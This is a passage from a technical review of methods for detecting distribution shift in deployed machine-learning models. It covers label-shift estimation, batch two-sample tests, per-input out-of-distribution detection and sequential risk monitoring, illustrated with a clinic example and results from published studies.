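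In the clinic's source data, 9% of patients were ill and flagged, 9% healthy and flagged, 1% ill and unflagged, and 81% healthy and unflagged. With 34% now flagged, the equations are

0.09 w(ill) + 0.09 w(healthy) = 0.34

0.01 w(ill) + 0.81 w(healthy) = 0.66

The solution is w(ill) = 3 and w(healthy) = 0.778. Multiplying by the old class shares of 10% and 90% gives an estimated prevalence of 30%. With two classes, the method reduces to a simple formula:

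prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30

After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had anticipated the estimator in 1966. The paper's own contributions were the theory and the use of modern classifiers on inputs with thousands of dimensions.

The method makes three assumptions. The change must be pure label shift. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, since the developer otherwise has no error rates for it. Finally, the confusion matrix must be invertible, which means that no class's pattern of predictions is a combination of the patterns for other classes. With two classes, this requires only that the model flag ill and healthy patients at different rates. The developer can check the third assumption on source data, but the first concerns the target,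 which has no labels.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate noisier. With 500 recent patients, the clinic's flag rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the error rates are known exactly, dividing by 0.90 − 0.10 gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the estimated prevalence. With a model that flagged 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, that standard error would be about 11 points.

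The general error bound has the same dependence on the classifier. For n source examples, m target examples and k classes, it is, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where K is a constant. The theorem calls σ the smallest eigenvalue of C, though the proof needs the smallest singular value, a measure of how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. For the clinic both are about 0.09. For the weaker model the smallest singular value is about 0.028, which makes the bound around ten times larger for the same weights.

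Even for a perfect classifier, σ cannot exceed the share of the rarest class in the source. In Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia example, the disease appears in 0.1% of training scans, so σ can be at most 0.001. They therefore recommend balanced training data when the developer can choose which examples to label. The bound is more useful for understanding what makes estimation hard than for deciding how much data to collect. It applies only when n exceeds 80 log n / σ², so the clinic would need about 120,000 labelled source cases.

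Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. If the clinic's model flagged 8% of patients, the formula would give a prevalence of −2.5%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. A flag rate of 95%, which label shift cannot produce, would give a prevalence of 106%. If a class is so rare that the model never predicts it, the matrix is not invertible. The developer can then use predicted probabilities instead of predicted labels, or merge the class with another.

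Lipton and colleagues correct a classifier by retraining it on source examples weighted by w(y), whereas Saerens and colleagues adjusted its outputs without retraining it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, the error in the estimated weights fell faster with sample size than the error of a kernel method that compares the inputs directly, and the kernel method could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. When no shift has occurred, a correction only adds noise, so Lipton and colleagues suggest applying it only after a test has found a shift.

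### From an estimate to a test

By the same equations, if C is invertible, every weight equals 1 exactly when the predicted labels have the same frequencies in source and target. Under label shift, the analyst can therefore test whether the class proportions have changed by comparing a sample of predictions from each. The clinic's chi-squared test on flags is one example. If the model outputs a probability for each class, the analyst can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each probability.

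Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 20,000 images each for training, reference and testing, after removing some of the fives from the source data. The false-alarm rate was correct when they removed none. When they removed half, the test had more power than a kernel test on the images and nearly as much as an infeasible test that compared the true labels. More training of the classifier increased the test's power.

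The test can also detect other types of shift. If P = Q, the predictions have the same distribution in both samples, so a difference between the prediction distributions always implies some shift in the data. Only under label shift is a change in the data guaranteed to change the distribution of predictions. For other shifts, how often the test detects them has to be measured empirically.

### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

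Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of compressing images before a test. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose colour photographs also fall into ten classes. Their representations were:

- the raw pixels, with no reduction;
- 32 principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most;
- 32 sparse random projections, each a random combination of a small share of the pixels;
- 32 features from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, both trained and with its initial random weights;
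- the label classifier's ten class probabilities (its softmax outputs), or only its predicted class;
- the output of a domain classifier.

For most representations, "Failing Loudly" uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension with a Bonferroni correction, and separately a joint MMD test. It uses a chi-squared test for predicted classes and a binomial test for the domain classifier's accuracy.

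They then altered the test images by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, or by rotating, moving and enlarging the images by small, medium or large amounts. They also made adversarial changes, small alterations computed to mislead the classifier. In other tests they removed images of one class, and in two further designs they combined medium image changes with a change in class proportions. The share of images affected, or of the class removed, was 10%, 50% or 100%. Sample sizes ran from 10 to 10,000 target images, except that the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because they require so much computation. Each result is an average over five random splits of the data.

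| Representation | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projections | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 33% | 56% | 77% |
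| Trained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Predicted class | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on class probabilities had the highest detection rate at all three sample sizes. They beat the same tests on raw pixels by 11 percentage points with 100 images, 16 with 1,000 and 7 with 10,000. Predicted classes did much worse than probabilities, so much of the information must lie in the classifier's confidence. But with MMD, class probabilities did worse than the untrained autoencoder at both sample sizes tested. The domain classifier did poorly on small samples because training it used half of the images.

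These percentages average over the simulated shifts, and a different selection would have produced different ones. Results for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on class probabilities varied widely by type of shift:

| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Large noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small image change | 30% | 70% | 93% |
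| Medium image change | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large image change | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial change | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Some or all of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium image change, and one class reduced | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium image change, and only one class left | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The failure to detect small noise is not very worrying, because noise that hardly changes the classifier's outputs can hardly change its accuracy on the same images. The weak result for removed classes is more surprising, because removing a class is a label shift, which Lipton and colleagues designed the test to detect.

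A rough calculation explains the observed detection rate of 70%. If a class with 10% of the examples disappears, the two distributions of that class's predicted probability differ by at most about 0.10. With ten tests and a Bonferroni correction, a gap of this size becomes significant at about 600 examples in each sample. Removing half the class produces a gap of about 0.047, which requires about 2,700 examples, and removing a tenth of it requires over 70,000. With 10,000 images, the test should therefore detect two of the three severities, which is close to 70%. Even a valid test for label shift can need a lot of data when the shift affects one class out of ten.

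Similarly, the test detected shifts more often when they affected a larger share of the images. With 100 images, it detected 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the data and 64% of those that affected all of it.

### Harmless shifts that raise an alarm

Some detected shifts had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. The COIL-100 collection contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used views from 0° to 175° as the source and those from 180° to 355° as the target. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was about as accurate on the new views as on the old ones. When the researchers shuffled the angles randomly between source and target, the tests found no shift.

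The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual test images showed a six. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and those in the test set are more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. This shift, too, appeared to be harmless.

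Rabanser and colleagues also used the domain classifier to judge whether a shift is harmful. The analyst ranks target examples by how confidently the domain classifier assigns them to the target, obtains true labels for the top-ranked examples, and measures the original model's accuracy on them. If accuracy is much lower than on source data, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the sample. They acknowledged that access to correct labels is a strong assumption.

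Labelling the top-ranked examples is an efficient way to look for problems, but those examples are not a random sample. If a tenth of the images are badly rotated, they will fill the top of the ranking, and the measured accuracy will be the accuracy on those images, not on the whole batch. The ranking also depends only on the inputs, so it cannot identify cases where the correct label has changed but the input looks the same.

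### A reproduction and a test on shopping data

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the *Failing Loudly* experiments at Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company. They reproduced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels and on random projections, and the MMD test on raw pixels. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They did not repeat the test on class probabilities, so they did not check the main finding of *Failing Loudly*.

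Their breakdown does show that tests on raw pixels can miss adversarial shifts. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, neither Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected any, and MMD detected 7%. In the original study, tests on the class probabilities detected 83% of adversarial shifts across the two datasets. This difference makes sense because adversarial changes barely alter the pixels but are designed to alter the classifier's outputs.

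Pullu and colleagues also ran tests on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's live recommendations. The table has no outcome column, so they created a yes-or-no label and changed the rule behind it partway through the data. The tests included this label along with the other columns, so they did not test the inputs alone.

Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each column raised an alarm at every point, before and after the change, because of two identifier columns. The reference rows and the new rows came from different parts of the data, which produced a gap of about 0.20 in these columns regardless of drift, compared with about 0.06 in the label. A monitoring team can avoid this by leaving out identifiers or sampling both sets of rows the same way.

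An MMD test did better. When the change altered 5% to 10% of labels over the whole stream, the test detected it in 80.4% of the affected windows and raised false alarms in 3.2% of the others. Some of the unaffected windows were also used to set the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate may be higher. The test approximated the kernel with random Fourier features, a few hundred random functions of the data, which make the computing time grow in proportion to the number of rows.

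The test detected none of the weak changes, which altered less than 0.6% of labels, even though there seems to have been enough data. At full strength, the weak change raised the label's frequency by about 0.6 percentage points. With 100,000 reference rows and millions of new ones, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.13 points if the rows were independent. A test on the label alone might therefore have detected a change that the joint test missed.

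### What a reduced representation misses

A representation with fewer dimensions maps many different inputs to the same values. If the inputs change but the distribution of those values does not, the test cannot detect the change. Rabanser and colleagues noted that such cases are easy to construct, but speculated that they may be very rare when no adversary is involved.

If a change leaves every individual output the same, it cannot affect the model's predictions on those inputs. But a change can also alter individual outputs while leaving their overall distribution the same, and this kind of shift can be harmful. Suppose prevalence at the clinic falls from 10% to 5% while a new scanner raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 14.2%. The model still flags 18% of patients, because 4.5% are ill and flagged and 13.5% are healthy and flagged. No test on the flags could detect this compound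 shift, even though the share of flagged patients who are ill has fallen from a half to a quarter.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, created the first situation exactly. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers that convert each image into 1,024 internal features h and compute their outputs as z = Wh + b. Adding any vector δ for which Wδ = 0 changes the features but not the outputs. Only 11 of each classifier's 18 outputs are active, so the features can shift in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any active output. The researchers shifted the features in such a direction by three different amounts in each model. An MMD test on the features detected all six shifts, while an MMD test on five of the outputs detected none. Prediction error did not change, because the outputs were the same by construction.

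They also applied 30 ordinary image changes, such as blur, rotation and lower contrast. With 200 images in each sample, the feature test detected the shift in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

The feature test also missed some changes, because it used only 64 principal components of the features. It detected none of the changes that Badea and colleagues placed outside those components. In two other models, they raised every output by a constant. The output test detected all four of the larger changes, while the feature test detected none.

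### Output tests on medical images

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) provide some evidence on whether an output test can miss natural shifts. They used 130,486 retinal images and a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They simulated shifts by restricting the target data to one group of patients or images, then compared Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs with tests based on a learned kernel and a domain classifier.

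The domain classifier did best overall, although it had done poorly on small samples in *Failing Loudly*. Here it had a separate training set. With 500 training images, it detected every shift towards lower-quality images or patients with other eye diseases in test samples of 500 images. The output tests matched it on patients with other eye diseases, even with only 100 test images, but they missed a shift to female patients only and a shift to Latin American patients only. The domain classifier detected the shift to female patients 79% of the time, but needed 30,000 training images.

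Neither missed shift would have done much harm, because the model's grading accuracy was 87% overall, 88% for women and 87% for Latin American patients. Koch and colleagues point out that the power of output tests depends on changes in the model's predictions, which is a weakness for finding shifts in general but may be an advantage for finding those that matter. Output tests also need no training data from deployment.

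Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found a similar division in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. When they changed the prevalence of disease or another label, tests on the task model's outputs clearly worked best. When they changed the proportion of women in the X-ray data, the output tests detected fewer than 5% of shifts, no more than the expected false alarm rate. With 250 mammography examinations, output tests detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD tests on image features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights.

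These shifts changed only the proportions of real images and involved no adversary. Rabanser and colleagues' speculation therefore seems too optimistic, at least for tests that rely on the outputs of a single task.

The results also depended on which network produced the features. A network trained for one diagnosis can discard information about a patient's sex or the scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. Tests on features from these networks detected 85% of the shifts in sex with 250 test images and all of them with 1,000. A self-supervised network trained on everyday photographs did about as well as one trained on medical images, and sometimes better, so a hospital may not need to train its own.

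But the feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of test with a Bonferroni correction across them. With 1,000 test images, the combination detected over 80% of cases for nearly every shift. The correction reduces power, but combining the tests seems worthwhile when the type of shift is unknown in advance.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic, natural shift in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, a period that includes the arrival of COVID-19. They combined a classifier's outputs for 14 conditions with features from an autoencoder, then ran an MMD test on the combined data, with 500 images in each rolling window. The test detected the shift caused by COVID-19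 after a delay. Over the same period, the model's average AUROC, which measures how reliably it ranks patients with a condition above those without it, stayed roughly stable.

They then added extra patients from chosen groups, with 4,000 images in each sample. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30%. Testing the outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined test. This differs from the results of Roschewitz and colleagues, perhaps because 14 outputs retain more information about a patient than the output for a single disease.

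Sample size still limited the test, even with the combined representation. When Kore and colleagues increased the proportion of men, the test reached significance at a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

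## Testing a batch versus judging a single input

A clinic that needs months to collect enough scans for a batch test still has to decide what to do with each scan as it arrives. Per-input out-of-distribution detection is meant for that decision. A detector scores how much an input differs from the training data, and if the score passes a threshold, the system abstains or refers the case to a person. A batch test instead compares two distributions, and an alarm is a reason to investigate the data source or retrain the model.

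By 2019 researchers were working on both testing batches for shift and judging single inputs, but a method that does one of these tasks well can be almost useless for the other. Rabanser and colleagues noted that with only one target example, shift detection becomes anomaly detection, and that their batch tests cannot determine whether any given example is out of distribution.

### Small shifts and single strange inputs

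Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises by δ = 0.3. The best single-input score is then the value itself. Its AUC (the AUROC of the previous section) is the probability that a random new input scores higher than a random old one:

AUC = Φ(δ/√2) = Φ(0.212) = 0.58

An uninformative score would have an AUC of 0.5. If the clinic sets the threshold to refer the highest-scoring 5% of old inputs to a person, it will refer only 8.9% of new ones. Changing the threshold does not help much, because the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 88% under any rule.

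The mean of 200 inputs has a standard error of 1/√200 = 0.071, so it lies 4.2 standard errors from the old mean. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects the shift 99.5% of the time, and 69 inputs are enough for 80% power. These figures treat the old mean as known. If the old mean is estimated from a reference sample of 200, the difference is 3.0 standard errors.

Now suppose that the feature has not shifted, but one input in a batch of 10,000 is 10 standard deviations above the mean. It moves the batch mean by a tenth of a standard error. It changes the cumulative distribution by at most 0.0001, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 10,000 examples on each side needs a gap of 0.019 to detect a shift. But a rule that flags any input more than five standard deviations from the mean would catch it, and would have only a 0.6% chance of flagging any of 10,000 ordinary inputs.

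A batch test that used the largest value instead of the mean would detect the strange input. But at the 5% level, it would detect the 0.3 shift in a batch of 10,000 only about 18% of the time, even though the batch's mean has moved by 30 standard errors. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their simulations. With 10,000 images, the best method detected 86% of shifts that affected every image and 66% of those that affected a tenth of them. They suggested that outlier detection might work better when only a tenth of the images are affected.

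### What single-input detection has to assume

The example above assumed we knew which way the mean would move, but usually nobody knows in advance what new inputs will look like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no single-input test can beat chance against every alternative. A detector reduces each input to one number, and many different inputs usually share the same number. A new distribution Q can therefore move probability among inputs that share a number without changing how often each number occurs. The detector then flags new and old inputs equally often at every threshold.

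In their example, P has two independent standard normal features. The detector flags inputs with a low density under P, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Inputs from Q are drawn from P, but if the two features have opposite signs, the sign of the second is flipped. The flip doesn't change the distance, so the detector has an AUC of exactly 0.5 even though it uses the exact density of P.

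A batch test that compares how the features relate would need few inputs. In a batch of 20 inputs from Q, all 20 have matching signs, which would happen in about one in a million batches of that size from P. A test that pools the densities would fail at any batch size, because the densities have the same distribution under P and Q. A single-input detector designed for Q could flag every input with matching signs and reach an AUC of 0.75, but it would also flag half of the inputs from P.

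Zhang and colleagues also showed that errors are unavoidable when new inputs can fall where old ones do. Detection can be impossible even when the two sets never overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves this for detectors from a class of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that allowing any detector, and any finite amount of training data, does not solve the problem. A finite sample is compatible with many different ranges of ordinary inputs, so an input that lies between two training examples could be ordinary or out-of-distribution.

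Detection becomes learnable if ordinary and alien inputs are at least some minimum distance apart, or if the two sets don't overlap and one of their densities is sufficiently smooth. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often work in practice. This is plausible for photographs of unfamiliar objects, but much less so when a deployment receives the same kinds of input in different proportions.

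### Why label shift can look ordinary

Because pure label shift only mixes the old classes in new proportions, every target input is one that the source could have produced. The density ratio is

q(x)/p(x) = Σ_y [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x)

If prevalence at the clinic rises from 10% to 30%, ill patients become three times as common, so no kind of scan can increase in frequency by more than that. Even a detector given every patient's true diagnosis would separate new patients from old with an AUC of only 0.60. It would score the scans of ill patients highest, but the model was trained to recognize those scans, so there would be no reason to treat them as unfamiliar.

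The same applies when researchers simulate label shift by removing images of one class. The remaining images are unaltered, so the change in the mixture can be detected only by comparing groups of images. Pullu and colleagues describe MMD tests as detecting such shifts through their indirect effect on the inputs.

### Typicality tests on small groups

Some methods apply a per-input score to a small group. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from a failure of generative models, which estimate the density p(x) of their training data. One such model, Glow, gives photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on, so a detector that flags low likelihoods would accept the house numbers.

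They attributed this to the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. A standard normal distribution in d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but almost all draws lie about √d away. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, that distance is about 55. A point at the centre has a very high likelihood, but the model would almost never generate it. They therefore tested whether the likelihoods in a group of M inputs were typical, meaning neither too low nor too high:

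ε̂ = | (1/M) Σₘ [−log p(xₘ)] − H |

Here H is the model's entropy, which they estimated as the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew groups of M held-out ordinary images and calculated ε̂ for each group. They aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate, but the measured rate reached 5% for one model.

| Model and training images | New images | Groups of 2 flagged | Groups of 10 | Groups of 25 |
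|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Printed letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well, flagging 44% of pairs of house numbers and every group of ten. Most of the power therefore seems to come from pooling the inputs and looking for a difference in either direction.

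The typicality test fails when the new data's likelihoods resemble those of the training data. PixelCNN, another generative model, gave printed letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing. An MMD test that also used the original images flagged every group of ten. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of groups from the similar CIFAR-100 collection, even with 150 images per group.

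Zhang and colleagues disputed the explanation. They thought it more likely that the true CIFAR-10 distribution could never produce a house number, which would mean that the model's density is wrong. A small error would be enough to give house numbers the higher density. Suppose the true distribution P spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and the model wrongly moves 1% of the total to 10,000 images outside that set. Each outside image then has a slightly higher probability than each ordinary one, yet the average log-likelihood of ordinary images falls by only 0.01. On this account, a typicality test works by compensating for a known error in the model. They acknowledged that their assumption about the true distribution is untestable, but it seems the more natural reading of these image pairs.

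### Batch tests on per-input scores

The scores from any single-input detector can be used in a two-sample test. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 detection scores for each image, then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a window of new images with 1,000 reference images. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For images of unfamiliar objects, the combined score had an AUC of 0.93 on single images and 0.96 on windows of three. Eight images per window were enough to separate fully shifted windows from ordinary ones perfectly.

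These images were easy to recognize as new. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) included subtler changes, such as noise, small rotations and adversarial alterations. They measured each prediction's uncertainty by its entropy and used a t-test to compare the mean in each window with that in the source data. With a standard ImageNet classifier and windows of 1,000 images, the t-test had an AUC of 0.90, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all the class probabilities had an AUC of about 1.

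Their own detector used the same entropy score much more effectively. It sets ten confidence thresholds, each of which could serve as a rule for abstaining. For each threshold, it calculates a lower bound on the share of ordinary inputs that should pass, then adds up how far the new window falls below these bounds. With windows of 50 images, it had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the t-test on entropy and 0.87 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. But it responds only to falls in confidence, so it would miss a shift that makes the model more confident.

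Conformal p-values put different detectors' scores on a common scale. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare an input's score with those of n ordinary examples kept out of training. If low scores indicate outliers, the p-value is

(1 + number of held-out scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

For manual review, as in fraud detection, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then limit the expected share of ordinary cases among those flagged.

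With 1,000 held-out examples, none of these p-values can be below about 0.001, and about ten of 10,000 ordinary inputs will reach that minimum. The input 10 standard deviations from the mean would therefore tie with those ordinary inputs, although its raw score is far more extreme.

Fisher's method combines the p-values into a batch test by adding up their logarithms. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same held-out examples. Bates and colleagues showed that, for large samples, this dependence raises a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% to 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the held-out set. Their formula gives about 12% when the two are the same size. Adjusting the test's threshold corrects the false-alarm rate.

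The best way to combine p-values depends on the shift. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, explain that Fisher's method suits many weak signals, while the Simes method, which tests for unusually small p-values, suits a few strong ones. Their procedure chooses among several tests and classifiers while avoiding the inflated false-alarm rate that comes from trying them all and keeping the best result. It can also give a lower bound on the number of outliers in a batch without identifying them. On particle-collision data with 10,000 events in each test set, this bound was much more informative than trying to identify outliers individually.

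### A comparison on aerial images

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares both approaches on the same data, with drones as the intended application. The researchers trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and used other collections as the shifted data, keeping only the classes that the collections shared. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the UCMerced collection.

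Six single-input detectors separated the two collections with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one collection correctly, they misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. The shared classes probably made the task harder, since the new images showed familiar kinds of scene. The window tests used 16, 32 or 64 images, and their detection rates generally rose with window size, though the Cramér–von Mises test already did well at 16. These rates come only from shifted windows, so they do not measure how often a test would raise a false alarm.

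The single-input scores are weak, but averaging them over a batch would probably be enough to detect a shift. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.73 corresponds to a shift of 0.87 standard deviations. The mean of 16 scores from shifted inputs would then lie about 3.5 standard errors from the old mean.

The single-input detectors took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image. The study also timed the window tests, but didn't count the time needed to fill a window. A drone that takes one image a second would need 16 to 64 seconds to do so, which could matter far more than the computing time. That delay may be acceptable for deciding whether to continue a survey, but not for avoiding an obstacle.

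### Using both in one system

A deployed system can use the same scores for both tasks. The single-input detector acts on each case as it arrives, and the system stores every score for a later batch test. The simplest batch test is to count referrals. In the 0.3-shift example, the expected number of referrals among 200 inputs rises from 10 to about 18, an increase of 2.6 standard errors. This is weaker evidence than the shift in the mean, which is 4.2 standard errors, but counting referrals requires no extra model.

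The stored sample should include the referred cases, because otherwise the batch test would exclude the most unusual inputs. A second test on the model's outputs or features can detect changes that the detector's score does not capture. After an alarm, the score can help staff choose cases to examine, but they need other evidence to decide whether the shift affects accuracy.

A single-input detector that refers 5% of ordinary inputs to staff will do so indefinitely, which may be too much work for them. A stricter threshold would reduce these referrals but miss more alien inputs. A batch test gives no protection until it has collected its sample. If the clinic takes 20 scans a day, a test on 200 scans needs ten days of data, and by then the model will have assessed all of those patients. Neither method can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

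## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A change in a model's inputs does not always make the model worse. The clinic's flag rate rises to 34% under all three explanations, but the model is still 90% accurate if the disease has spread, 82% if referrals have changed and 74% if the new scanner is at fault. Researchers disagree about what to monitor to find harmful shifts.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue for monitoring the model's error directly. They call a shift benign if it does not raise the model's risk (its expected loss) by more than a tolerance the user sets in advance. Alarms about benign shifts cause delays and cost money. They consider the distinction between covariate shift and label shift irrelevant to deciding when to raise an alarm, since both can be benign. In one of their examples,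 the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the classes barely overlap, so a model that separated them before the shift still does.

Engineers watch a model's inputs because the labels they need to count errors often come late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan. However, input drift correlates only weakly with lost performance. Badea and colleagues add that outputs can stay nearly stable under changes that later cause failures in a subgroup of patients or in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

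Both arguments seem right, depending on how long labels take to arrive. An input alarm adds little if labels arrive within days, but if they take a year, a team that waits to measure errors will act on bad predictions for that year.

Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on which loss is monitored. If the disease has spread, the clinic's accuracy stays at 90%, but the share of all patients who are ill and unflagged triples from 1% to 3%. Suppose the model predicts the risks that matched the old data, 50% for flagged patients and 1.2% for the rest. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, then doubles from 0.055 to 0.114.

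### Testing the error rate as labels arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the risk on the target, R_Q, with the risk on the source, R_P. Their null hypothesis is that any increase is within the tolerance ε:

R_Q ≤ R_P + ε

The loss must be bounded, because otherwise a few enormous losses could dominate the true risk without appearing in the sample. The test has three steps:

1. From held-out labelled source data, compute an upper confidence bound U on the source risk, which fails with probability at most δ/2.
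2. After each new labelled target example, compute a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the target risk.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε.

Lₜ is "time-uniform", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ/2, it lies below the true risk at every sample size simultaneously. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ, however often the team checks. An ordinary confidence bound holds only at one sample size chosen in advance. In a simulation with a nominal error rate of 10%, an ordinary bound's error rate quickly exceeded 10% under continuous checking. Corrections for multiple testing fixed this but gave looser bounds than the time-uniform method.

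Suppose the clinic has a source error rate of 10%, a tolerance of five percentage points and δ = 5%. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 labelled source cases left a margin of about 2.5 points between the estimated source risk and U. With the same margin here, the alarm goes off only if Lₜ exceeds 17.5%. The table gives rough numbers of labels, based on a common type of time-uniform bound and assuming that the margin shrinks to 0.8 points with 10,000 source cases.

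| | Error rate now | Labels needed, 1,000 source cases | Labels needed, 10,000 source cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease spread | 10% | no alarm expected | no alarm expected |
| Referrals changed | 18% | 55,000 | 2,800 |
| New scanner | 26% | 250 | 170 |

The test detects the shift from the scanner quickly, but it is nearly useless for the changed referrals until the clinic has a better estimate of the model's original performance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

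Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test, with a tolerance of 10%, on handwritten digits altered by blur, displacement or added zigzag lines. Only displacement consistently harmed their neural network. To a human eye it is arguably the mildest of the three, so people are evidently poor judges of which shifts will hurt a model. In another experiment, they added fog to CIFAR-10 photographs at three levels of severity, and only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful.

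When the target keeps drifting, the test applies to the average risk over all labelled examples so far. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* tests the same quantity. In this average, a long period of good performance can hide a recent decline. If the clinic's model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 cases and 26% after that, its average error passes 17.5% only after about 880 further cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe a version that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of the tests detects a harmful shift. This version has a weaker guarantee, which is that on average at least 1/δ examples pass before a false alarm. At δ = 5% that is only 20 examples, so the user must choose a far smaller δ.

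The labelled examples also have to represent the cases the clinic cares about. If only flagged patients receive a follow-up examination, the test measures the error rate only among flagged patients. An alarm establishes that the risk has risen, but explaining why requires other methods.

### Adapting to mild covariate shift

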